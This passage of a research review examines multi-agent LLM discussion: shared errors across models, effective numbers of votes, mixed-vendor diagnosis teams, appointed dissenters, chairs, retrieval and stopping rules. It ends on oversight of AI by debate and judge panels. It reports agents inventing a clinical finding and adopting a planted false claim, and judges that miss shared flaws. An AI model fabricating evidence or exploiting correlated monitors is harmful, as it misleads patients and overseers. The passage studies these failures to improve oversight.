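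Agents can be right to consider a peer's identity. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, a peer's stated record on similar questions mattered more than its status. All three models gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description. That is sensible if the record is accurate, so removing every label may also discard useful information about whom to trust.

Hiding an agent's earlier answer and removing the labels tend to have opposite effects. Hiding the answer made three of the four models in *Silent Dissent* yield more often, while removing the labels but leaving both answers visible usually made agents yield less. If conformity is the main concern, it therefore seems better to show each agent its own first answer among the others without saying whose it is. Llama's results were reversed, which is a reason to test this on the particular model first.

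## Whether different models make different early mistakes

An agent can correct a peer's early error only if it doesn't share that error. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with copies of GPT-4o, about half of the agents that kept a wrong answer when working alone had no peer with the right one. Designers can instead build a group from several companies' models, but this won't help much if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

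### Three doctors from one company or three

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, tested the idea with three agents playing doctors. The agents were either copies of one model or one each of OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They spoke in turn, with no blind round, and each ranked ten diagnoses after reading everything said so far. A supervisor, normally o4-mini, commented on the discussion and wrote the final list. The table gives results for about 500 rare-disease cases from three collections.

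| Doctors | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemini alone | 37.6% | 56.4% |
| Claude alone | 29.4% | 55.4% |
| Three copies of o4-mini | 32.7% | 52.3% |
| Three copies of Gemini | 36.6% | 51.9% |
| Three copies of Claude | 33.3% | 57.1% |
| One of each | 39.3% | 61.4% |

The mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first more often than any other, but it beat Gemini alone by only 1.7 percentage points. That lead is uncertain, because the combined figures don't quite match the results for the separate collections, which together give 38.8% for the mixed team and 37.8% for Gemini, a difference of about five cases. The mixed team had a clearer lead in how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list of ten, so the different models seem to have helped more by suggesting diagnoses than by ranking them.

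Some teams made up of copies of one model did worse than that model working alone. On the largest collection, Gemini ranked the right diagnosis first in 36.2% of cases alone and 33.8% as a team. On a collection of 88 cases, that figure fell from 47.7% alone to 43.2% as a team, and the share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere in its list of ten fell from 70.5% to 59.1%. Yuan and colleagues say that Claude also did worse as a team on those 88 cases, but it ranked the right diagnosis first more often than it did alone. Its clearest loss was a small drop in how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list. Yuan and colleagues suspect that copies reinforce one another's mistakes. The o4-mini supervisor may also have dropped some of Gemini's correct diagnoses from the final list.

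The supervisor complicates the other comparisons too, since a team of three Geminis with an o4-mini supervisor already contains two companies' models. On DiagnosisArena, a set of complex published cases, Gemini alone was right 20.0% of the time and Claude 19.4%. With o4-mini supervising, the Gemini team scored 33.9% and the Claude team 32.7%, close to the 32.1% that o4-mini scored alone. The mixed team scored 36.36% and the team of three o4-mini copies scored 35.76%, a difference of one case out of 165.

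Yuan and colleagues tried other supervisors on the smallest collection, which has 40 cases. The mixed team had a small but consistent lead over the best team of copies, of two cases under o4-mini, three under Gemini and six under Claude. Changing only the supervisor from o4-mini to Gemini raised the score of the three o4-mini doctors from 15% to 32.5%, so a single different model in the right position may provide much of the benefit of mixing models.

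A mixed team can also lose a correct diagnosis. One patient had stretch marks, high levels of uric acid and fat in the blood, and failing kidneys. The o4-mini agent spoke first and gave the right diagnosis, focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, which is scarring of the kidney's filters. Gemini ranked it sixth, and Claude left it out in favour of hormonal and metabolic disorders that also explained the stretch marks. The o4-mini agent dropped it on its next turn, and no agent listed it again. When three copies of o4-mini discussed the same patient, they ranked the right diagnosis first throughout.

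In another case, the mixed team found a rare syndrome that the o4-mini agents had missed. The patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. Gemini suggested cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, and the o4-mini agent then ranked it first. But the published transcript also shows how agents can create false evidence. Gemini later called gaps in the patient's ribs "a pivotal finding", although the case description mentioned an abnormal chest and no rib gaps. The gaps had come up only in an agent's description of the syndrome. Claude accepted the finding and became more confident.

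Barnett and colleagues pooled doctors' diagnoses without a discussion. Yuan and colleagues did not do this with the three models' first lists, so their results can't show whether the mixed team benefited from talking or just from having three different sources of diagnoses.

### How often different models share an error

When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

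Using models from different companies removes only a little of this overlap. In the second set, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by 7.6. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing predicts. This doesn't make a group any safer, because a shared anchor also makes a wrong answer tempting.

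Multiple-choice tests may also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without answer options. At least one model was nearly always right when given options, but every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions without them. When dozens of models choose among four options, one can easily be right by luck. Diagnosis usually has no list of options, so the results without options are the better guide to it.

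The amount of overlap varies between comparisons. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores for how far their responses strayed from the intended one across 62 tasks, while the other models' scores correlated at about 0.90. These scores are weaker evidence about shared wrong answers than a direct count of those answers, because two models could stray equally far in different directions, or equally little for different reasons.

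At the other extreme, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because sensible forecasters all give an unlikely event a low probability and so err in the same direction when it happens.

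### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into an effective number of votes. Score each judge's error as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of that score. If n judges err independently, the variance of their average error is σ²/n. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the variance is

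σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount. Setting the two variances equal gives

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

This is the formula that Batra and colleagues used for three agents. Kohli applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

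9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

If the correlation stayed the same, three judges would be equivalent to 1.68 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of 100 people determined the correct answers, so a model's error on an ambiguous sentence may be a reasonable reading. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

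Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with one judge per family was worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine-judge panel was worth, because Kohli kept the best judge from each family and those judges tended to fail on the same questions.

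The effective number of votes has two limitations for anyone designing a discussion. It measures independence, not accuracy, so a panel of judges that guess at random would score very well. It also depends only on how pairs of models err together, and Chen proves that this pairwise information cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions and no two models' errors are correlated. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. If the number of wrong models is always one or three, with each possible pattern equally common, the pairwise statistics are the same, but all three are wrong on 25%. If the number is always zero or two, again with each pattern equally common, they are never all wrong. A designer therefore has to count the questions that every model got wrong.

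### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Several studies find that the mistakes of accurate models are more alike than those of weak models. In Kim and colleagues' first set, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 percentage points higher. Agreement was only 2.2 points higher when models shared a developer.

Two accurate models agree often simply because they are both usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

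similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and err independently, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%. They would therefore be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42, which is their agreement above the expected level (0.147) divided by the maximum possible (0.347). The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

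Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), several panels chose the better of two responses to each of 400 prompts. The table includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company.

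| Panel | Average judge right | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

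The panel worth the fewest independent votes was the most accurate, because its members were seldom wrong. If two leading models are each wrong on 8% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 4.8%, of questions. The same calculation gives about 16% for two of the small models. Better models share fewer errors in total, but when one of these two leading models is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

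A small model would disagree with a leading one much more often, but the small model would usually be wrong. Given average error rates of 11% for the leading model and 34% for the small one, and a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors, only the small model would be right on about 6% of questions, and only the leading model on about 29%. The small model's independence helps only if the group can tell its good objections from its bad ones. By comparison, two equally accurate leading models would each be right in half of their disagreements.

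Faulty answer keys could account for part of the trend. If a key is wrong on 3% of two-option questions and two models independently make real mistakes on 5%, their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.33, because both are marked wrong on the same faulty questions. The same faulty key would add only about 0.02 to the correlation between models that are wrong a third of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random barely changed the correlation in their set of small models, but that test cannot rule out a larger effect among leading models.

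Higher accuracy also doesn't fully explain why the leading models make similar errors. On a second task, judging the safety of responses, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged only 71% accuracy, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The three Gemini models averaged 65% with a correlation of 0.32, about the same as the small models. The leading models may have learned similar views of what makes a response safe, from similar data or training. Hossain and colleagues tried one form of preference training on three small models, but it slightly reduced the correlation between their errors.

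### Whether personas and sampling provide real differences

Giving copies of one model different prompts or personas, or raising the temperature, would be an easier way to create variety than using different models. Most of the evidence suggests that these methods change how agents express themselves more than which mistakes they make.

Hossain and colleagues gave their small models two kinds of prompt, one asking for a direct choice and the other asking the judge to rate both responses before comparing them. On the main set of questions, judges with different prompts shared as many errors as judges with the same prompt. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.94. But Kohli made each change for all nine judges at once,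 so those results don't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) varied the personas within a group. They tested 23 small open-weight models with personas including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they measured how far apart the personas were in its internal representations, then formed teams of three with different levels of diversity, from nearly identical personas to personas as different as possible.

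Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on school maths, 4.2 on exam questions and 7.3 on everyday knowledge, compared with the same discussion without personas. More varied personas recovered part of the loss, but they did not make the agents disagree more in the blind round, so they did not supply different first hypotheses. Playing a part seems to have distracted these small models from the question. The more capable models lost less accuracy, so larger ones may lose none.

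Spreading the agents' temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 made no detectable difference to a majority vote either. Repeated samples from one model differ somewhat but share most of their errors. On a set of hard exam questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Kohli's formula equates three samples from one model to 1.15 independent votes and three different models to 1.63. A vote among three different models was also an average of 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three samples from one model.

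*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about discussion. It compared copies of one model with groups of different models, including a group made up of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the gain from variety came from using different underlying models, and personas added little.

### What a mixed group gains by talking

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether teams of different models benefit more from discussion than teams of copies of one model. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This is consistent with mixed teams more often including an agent that doesn't share the majority's mistake.

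Across 80 mixed teams of three models, however, a vote of nine blind answers did slightly better than three rounds of discussion, averaging 89.4% against 88.4%. Discussion could repair wrong majorities and still score lower because the vote used three blind answers from each model instead of one. If a model happened to get one answer wrong, its other two could outvote the error. Many of the wrong majorities that discussion repaired would probably never have formed in the larger vote.

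The models' ability mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%, and mixed teams fell in between. Ferreira and colleagues found the same order among the votes. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also reports that most mixed groups scored between the worst and best groups made up of copies of a single model, so replacing a strong model with a weaker one for variety can easily lower a group's score.

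*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that the effect of mixing models depended on which models were combined. It tested groups of ten agents, five from each of two small models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed group did worse than the better of the two single-model groups. On hard maths problems, a group combining Qwen and Llama scored 33.7%, while a group of only Qwen agents reached 58.8% through discussion. A group combining Llama and Ministral scored 62.0%, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for the two single-model groups. Agents in mixed groups gave way to their peers about as often as those in single-model groups.

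Designers could look for good combinations of models by measuring which ones fail on different questions. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) chose teams of three from eleven small models, based on their accuracy, how much their errors overlapped and how much the probabilities they gave each option differed. When a program trained on earlier answers combined the three models' outputs, these teams averaged 75.5% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone. The models never discussed the questions, so the gain came entirely from choosing and combining them.

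## Whether dissenting roles and new evidence keep the question open

When every agent in a group makes the same early mistake, none of them will object to it. Using different models makes this less common but does not prevent it, so some designers tell one agent to object whatever the others answer. Other designers let the agents look up new evidence. Both methods aim to stop the group from settling on an answer too early, but a dissenter can only use information its model already has, while new evidence may include a fact that every agent lacked.

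### An agent appointed to object

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dissenter, the Catfish Agent, to counter "silent agreement", in which agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. Agents in two earlier medical systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, did this on 61 to 89% of hard medical questions.

Answers reached by silent agreement were not always less accurate than the rest. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they made up 64.0% of all of MedAgents' answers but only 61.9% of its wrong ones, so they were right slightly more often than its other answers. For MDAgents, they made up 61.0% of all answers and 68.1% of wrong ones, so they were right less often.

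In the Catfish system, a moderator sorts each question by difficulty. On an easy question, the moderator answers alone and the Catfish Agent criticises the answer. On an intermediate one, several specialists answer independently and then comment in turn, while the Catfish Agent looks for missed alternatives and weak reasoning. It objects more forcefully the more readily the specialists agree. On the hardest questions, several teams work one after another, and the Catfish Agent chooses its own medical speciality. The moderator always makes the final decision.

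To find out which parts mattered, Wang and colleagues removed some of them and tested GPT-4o agents on the hard MedQA questions.

| Where the dissenter intervened | Right answers | Intermediate questions settled in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, without adjusting its tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
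| Both, adjusting its tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

Less silence is to be expected, because the system now includes an agent assigned to break it. The rise in accuracy is more important, but dissent may not explain all of it. A lone GPT-4o that refined its own answer scored 41% on the same questions, and AFlow, a system that searches for an effective workflow, scored 48%. On the medical questions from MMLU, the lone model outscored the Catfish system, 34.2% to 28.8%.

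### What happens to right answers

An appointed dissenter may also talk a group out of a right answer, but we can't tell from the MedQA result how often that happened. The questions came from a set chosen for its difficulty, and GPT-4o alone got only 32% of them right, so the dissenter had few right answers to overturn.

The rise in accuracy from 36% to 50% could equally have come from a careful dissenter that corrected 22% of the wrong answers and made none of the right ones wrong, or from an indiscriminate dissenter that corrected 39% of the wrong answers and made 30% of the right ones wrong. If the group had started with 80% of its answers right, the careful dissenter would have raised accuracy to 84%, while the indiscriminate one would have lowered it to 64%.

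Ke and colleagues' misdiagnosed cases leave the same doubt. In Lu and colleagues' fairer test, a critic helped two models but reduced the number of patients for whom GPT-OSS-20B got every choice right. An appointed dissenter can therefore make results much worse, at least with a small model that can't distinguish good objections from bad ones.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research on people suggests that an appointed dissenter helps less than a sincere one. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups where one member sincerely held a minority view with groups where one played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to come up with more solutions, and more original ones. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for what they already believed.

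Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in a 2002 experiment with employees and managers that groups whose members agreed preferred to read articles that supported their decision. Real disagreement within the group reduced this preference more than a devil's advocate did. In 2006, the team asked groups to choose a candidate in a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members initially favoured different candidates did better than groups that agreed, even when nobody favoured the right one. Disagreement seems to have helped by making people examine the facts for longer.

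These experiments may not carry over to agents, which have no feelings about whether a colleague means what it writes. But sincere dissent can also be evidence that the majority is wrong, and this advantage doesn't depend on feelings. Suppose a majority is wrong on 20% of questions, and a sincere dissenter objects on 60% of those questions and on 30% of the others. Its objection raises the chance that the majority is wrong from 20% to 33%. An objection from an agent that always objects leaves the chance at 20%, so the group can learn only from the content of its argument. The Catfish Agent can decline to intervene, so its objections could carry some information. But it also objects more strongly as agreement grows, and agents agree on right answers too, so a stronger objection doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

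Groups of agents often have sincere dissenters already. Shu's judges, for example, disagreed about most programs until they saw one another's verdicts. It may be better to protect such dissent than to replace it with an assigned dissenting role. *Group Perspective Matters* tries to do this with a small trained controller that selects whose responses each agent reads in the next round. The controller compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning, and can block a peer's message that it predicts will be harmful. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens than other discussion methods.

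### A chair can ignore objections

Many systems leave the final decision to a chair, so an objection matters only if the chair acts on it. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how a chair's instructions affect its decisions when the evidence stays the same. Seven agents played a spine surgery department and discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. A program replayed the case reports and risk assessments word for word in every run.

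The researchers changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy, who spoke before the chair. The chair was consultative, autocratic or avoidant, or had no set style. The department discussed each case three times with each kind of chair.

| Chair | Chose to operate now | Cases with the same decision in all three runs | Such cases expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set style | 57% | 50% | 25% |
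| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column shows why consistency can mislead. The autocratic chair chose to operate now in 56 of 60 runs, or 93.3%. If each run had picked that option at random with the same probability, all three runs would have agreed in about 81% of cases (0.933³). The chair's high consistency came mostly from giving nearly every patient the same answer. Bai and colleagues describe this as trading noise (scatter between runs) for bias (a shift of all the decisions in one direction).

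They measured bias relative to the chair with no set style, not to correct answers, so the results don't show which chair was best. The chairs disagreed mainly about when to operate, since they planned surgery, now or later, in 88 to 100% of runs. Even so, the number of tests they ordered shows how a prompt can close a question or keep it open. The autocratic chair ordered 0.7 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the chair with no set style and 5.1 for the avoidant chair. The avoidant chair asked for more tests before deciding in 95% of runs, but that doesn't show it could identify which patients needed them.

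One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking had worsened for two years. He had a compressed spinal cord, but his brain scan was also consistent with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can also impair walking. The chair with no set style reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned hydrocephalus. The man's real doctors had performed that operation first, and his walking continued to get worse. About a year later, after a test for hydrocephalus came back positive, they put in a shunt to drain the fluid. The consultative chair was just as consistent on this patient, but it chose to do more tests first, so agreement between runs was not enough to show whether a decision was hasty or cautious.

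Hearing more objections did not detectably change the chair's decisions. The deputy's objections rose from 3.4 to 6.2 per run with the consultative chair, mostly because the discussion more often went to a second round. That chair also had instructions to revise its plan when an objection had merit, but it still chose to operate now about as often as the chair with no set style. Bai and colleagues also cite *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), in which leadership styles affected how teams stuck with or recovered from a wrong first majority but made little difference to accuracy.

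### What retrieval adds

Pitre and colleagues, who catalogued the faults of failed discussions, also used the same questions to compare designs that differed in only one respect. Document retrieval made the largest difference. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two or more sources, it cut the share of wrong group answers from 74.6% to 36.4%, a drop of 38.2 percentage points (95% CI 32.7 to 43.8).

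Changes to the team had much less effect. Going from three agents to seven, assigning roles, or adding a supervisor that questioned the agents did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed a correct minority or failed to recover after an agent had answered "unknown". Supervised groups switched back and forth between answers less but were no more accurate.

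In the uncorrected scores on HotpotQA, teams with roles got 67 to 76% of the questions right, and teams given only the question got 32 to 39%. But the roles included agents that retrieved and read evidence, so that evidence probably explains most of the gap.

It is less clear whether retrieval prevents premature closure. Agents can't supply a fact they have never encountered, however long they keep the question open. Retrieval reduced the number of failed discussions with premature consensus, but that number would fall whenever fewer discussions failed. Among the discussions that still failed, groups with tools had a higher proportion of consensus errors.

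The medical exam questions also suggest that retrieval mainly supplies missing facts. Groups without tools got 62 to 65% of them right, and groups that could search textbooks and had assigned roles got 64%. The models may already have known most of what the textbooks contained but may have struggled to apply it to the patient. A misleading cue causes the same difficulty because it affects how much weight an agent gives to evidence it already has.

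### Evidence that agents never ask for

Retrieval can only help if agents look for the right information. In Braitsch and colleagues' tests on blood cancer cases, models working alone had to request clinical information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that could settle the exact diagnosis and guide treatment became available.

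Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. A more capable model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better, so the correlation does not prove that asking for more would have improved a particular model's score. Llama 3.3 70B made more requests per round than Kimi K2 Thinking (4.1 versus 3.0) but scored lower (40% versus 59%).

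Kimi K2 Thinking also provided one of the clearest examples of premature closure. It diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, and missed the patient's acute leukaemia.

In another case, the early diagnosis was correct but incomplete. A 56-year-old woman had received a stem cell transplant for myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. She had a fever, a dry cough and low oxygen. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking diagnosed an infection and kept that diagnosis through all three rounds. She did have an infection, and the evaluators judged the model's treatment of it sound, but the model never diagnosed the return of her original disease. In the last round, it proposed a bone marrow biopsy, but only to look for a different complication.

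A group might have done better if another agent had asked about a relapse. The model's written reasoning would have given that agent little warning, because poor searches often came with good explanations. Among the 17 models that revealed their full reasoning, 91% of the explanations met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, but the average accuracy of all 32 models was only 56%. A supervisor that judges only whether an argument is coherent could easily overlook a missing test.

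### Facts that disappear in discussion

Designers can divide the search among agents by giving each one different documents. The agents then have to combine the facts through discussion, as participants did in Stasser and Titus's experiment. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested what happens to those facts during discussion. They took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 public issues from news articles, broke the background of each into short factual statements, and marked the ones whose omission could change a reader's judgement.

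Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, either yes or no. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned, in groups where every agent read all the others.

| Model | Moral dilemmas, after one round | After three | News issues, after one round | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
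| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 47 | 66 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 | 93 | 77 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95 | 78 | 92 | 72 |

Human groups fail at such tasks partly because members never mention what only they know. These agents mentioned nearly all their critical facts before the discussion, then dropped many of them. Repeating an answer several times explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds on the news issues without reading one another's responses, they lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion. The lost facts also tended to be more specific than those that remained. Losing specific facts would be a serious problem in medicine, where a single detail may distinguish two similar diseases.

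An agent can leave a fact out of its answer and still take it into account, so the loss matters only if it affects judgement. Wan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 assess the facts that remained anywhere in the group by the third round. It judged that these facts gave a misleading picture of 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news issues. Another test used less divisive dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full background. The groups reached the wrong judgement in 19% of cases. Some of those errors may come from the agents' assigned starting positions rather than the lost facts, because the test does not separate the two effects.

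The groups also tended to return to the answer their underlying model would have given on its own. The final majority matched that answer in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and which agents read which others. With only two possible answers, chance would produce a match about half the time, so this tendency is slight to moderate. A match can also mean that the evidence favours that answer. Still, when copies of one model are assigned opposite positions, the discussion is probably less open than it looks at the start.

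Prompting agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed how many facts they retained. Agents can keep disagreeing while forgetting what they disagreed about, so appointing a dissenter would probably not solve this problem on its own.

Mixing models appears to help, but mostly because some models drop fewer facts than others. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 60% of the critical facts on the news issues, compared with an average of 56% when each model was in its own group.

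Sharing evidence can also introduce false information. Wan and colleagues gave one agent an invented claim about the news story and assigned it the opposite position from the other agents. The claim appeared in 59% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every such claim as invented when it could read the full article. Of the groups that picked up the claim early, only 13% had dropped it by the end.

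### When to stop

Every system needs a rule for ending the discussion, and many stop when the agents agree. Their agreement is more reliable when it comes early. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, 82% of discussions that ended in the first round reached the right answer, compared with 46% of those that went on longer. Discussions that reached the right answer were 3.7 times as likely to have ended in the first round as those that reached a wrong one. Most of these early agreements probably came on easy questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer could still treat early agreement as some evidence that the agents are right.

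Agreement after discussion is a much weaker sign that an answer is right. If a group agrees on nearly every question, whether it is right or wrong, its agreement does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shu's judges became almost unanimous after one round, but their accuracy hardly improved. Stated confidence is no better. Pitre and colleagues found that it rose more in discussions that ended with a wrong answer.

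A system could instead stop when the agents' ranked list of diagnoses no longer changes. This would let a group finish with two diagnoses still possible, without forcing its agents to agree. But a list can also be stable because no agent is looking for anything new. A stability rule would have accepted Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking's diagnosis of infection, because it stayed the same for three rounds.

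A fixed number of rounds limits the cost and removes any incentive to agree early, but it doesn't adjust to the case. Extra rounds brought no gain in Wunderlich and colleagues' comparison and lowered accuracy in Choi and colleagues' experiments with small models. A limit is still a sensible backstop, since more than a third of Pitre and colleagues' discussions lasted five rounds or longer.

A supervisor can adapt to the case, but its own habits also affect the decision. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the chair could ask for one more round before deciding. With the same patients and evidence, the autocratic chair never asked for another round, while the consultative chair took an average of 1.85 rounds.

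Unusually, the Catfish system keeps challenging its agents after they agree. It stops when two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement or when the discussion reaches its limit. This is better than accepting the first agreement, but it tests how firmly the agents hold their answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Agents anchored on the same early wrong answer may resist two challenges as easily as agents that are right.

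Under a rule tied to evidence, the group would instead stop only when nothing it could still find out would change its answer. Suppose a breathless patient has either heart failure, with a probability of 70%, or a blood clot in the lung, with a probability of 30%. A scan is positive in 95% of patients with a clot and 5% of those without one. A positive result would raise the probability of a clot to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 2%. The group should therefore order the scan before stopping, even if every agent favours heart failure.

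Now suppose the only remaining test is a blood test that is abnormal in 90% of patients with heart failure and 80% of those with a clot. The probability of heart failure would be 72% after an abnormal result and 54% after a normal one. Heart failure remains the more likely diagnosis either way, so the group can stop. In practice, the designer also has to weigh a test's cost against the harm of missing a disease, or the group would keep looking for less and less likely diseases.

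To apply such a rule, the program needs a record that the discussion can't alter. This record could list the blind-round answers, the evidence for and against each, the findings that no answer explains, and the tests that could separate the leading answer from its rivals. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared ledger of evidence and running checks before the group reaches consensus, but they tested neither.

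Bai and colleagues' results give some reason to think a list would help. Their program sent the chair a separate list of the warning signs that the neurologist considered relevant to the decision. The chair with no set style acted on 96% of the listed signs but only 47% of all warning signs, many of which appeared only in the transcript. The listed signs were also more important, which may explain part of the difference.

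Pitre and colleagues used a program to predict whether premature consensus would begin in the next round, based only on how the agents were divided, who had changed sides and how confident they were. It identified 69% of the discussions where this happened, and 60% of its warnings were correct. But about half the discussions with premature consensus ended in the right answer, so a warning is a reason to check the evidence, not to reject the answer. The researchers did not test whether acting on the warnings would improve the group's answers.

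An evidence-based rule can fail when a shared anchor keeps the right diagnosis off the list, because no test will be aimed at it. Unexplained findings can keep the question open even when nobody has thought of a rival answer. In the case of the woman with the transplant, infection could explain her fever and cough, but her low blood counts should have prompted a search for a relapse as well.

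## What this means for oversight by debate and committee

People often lack the time or expertise to check what AI systems produce, so researchers have proposed using other models to help. Two of these proposals resemble group discussion but combine the models' work differently.

In adversarial debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Developers would train the debaters by rewarding the one the judge picks. In a judge panel, or committee, several models each rate the same output and a program combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote.

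### Which findings carry over

Each debater argues its assigned side to the end, so neither can settle the question by conforming to the other. The judge may still anchor, for example on a prior belief or on whichever side speaks first. A model acting as judge may also accept a plausible but wrong argument, as GPT-4o often did in Hao and colleagues' tests. Both debaters are usually copies of one model, so if one misses a flaw in an argument, the other may also miss it.

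A panel has most of the problems of a discussion group. Its members tend to make the same mistakes, so Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. If members discuss the output before voting, they may talk one another out of a correct objection. These problems matter more in oversight than in an exam, because the overseer needs to know which verdicts to distrust as well as what the panel decided.

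### What a judge gains from a debate

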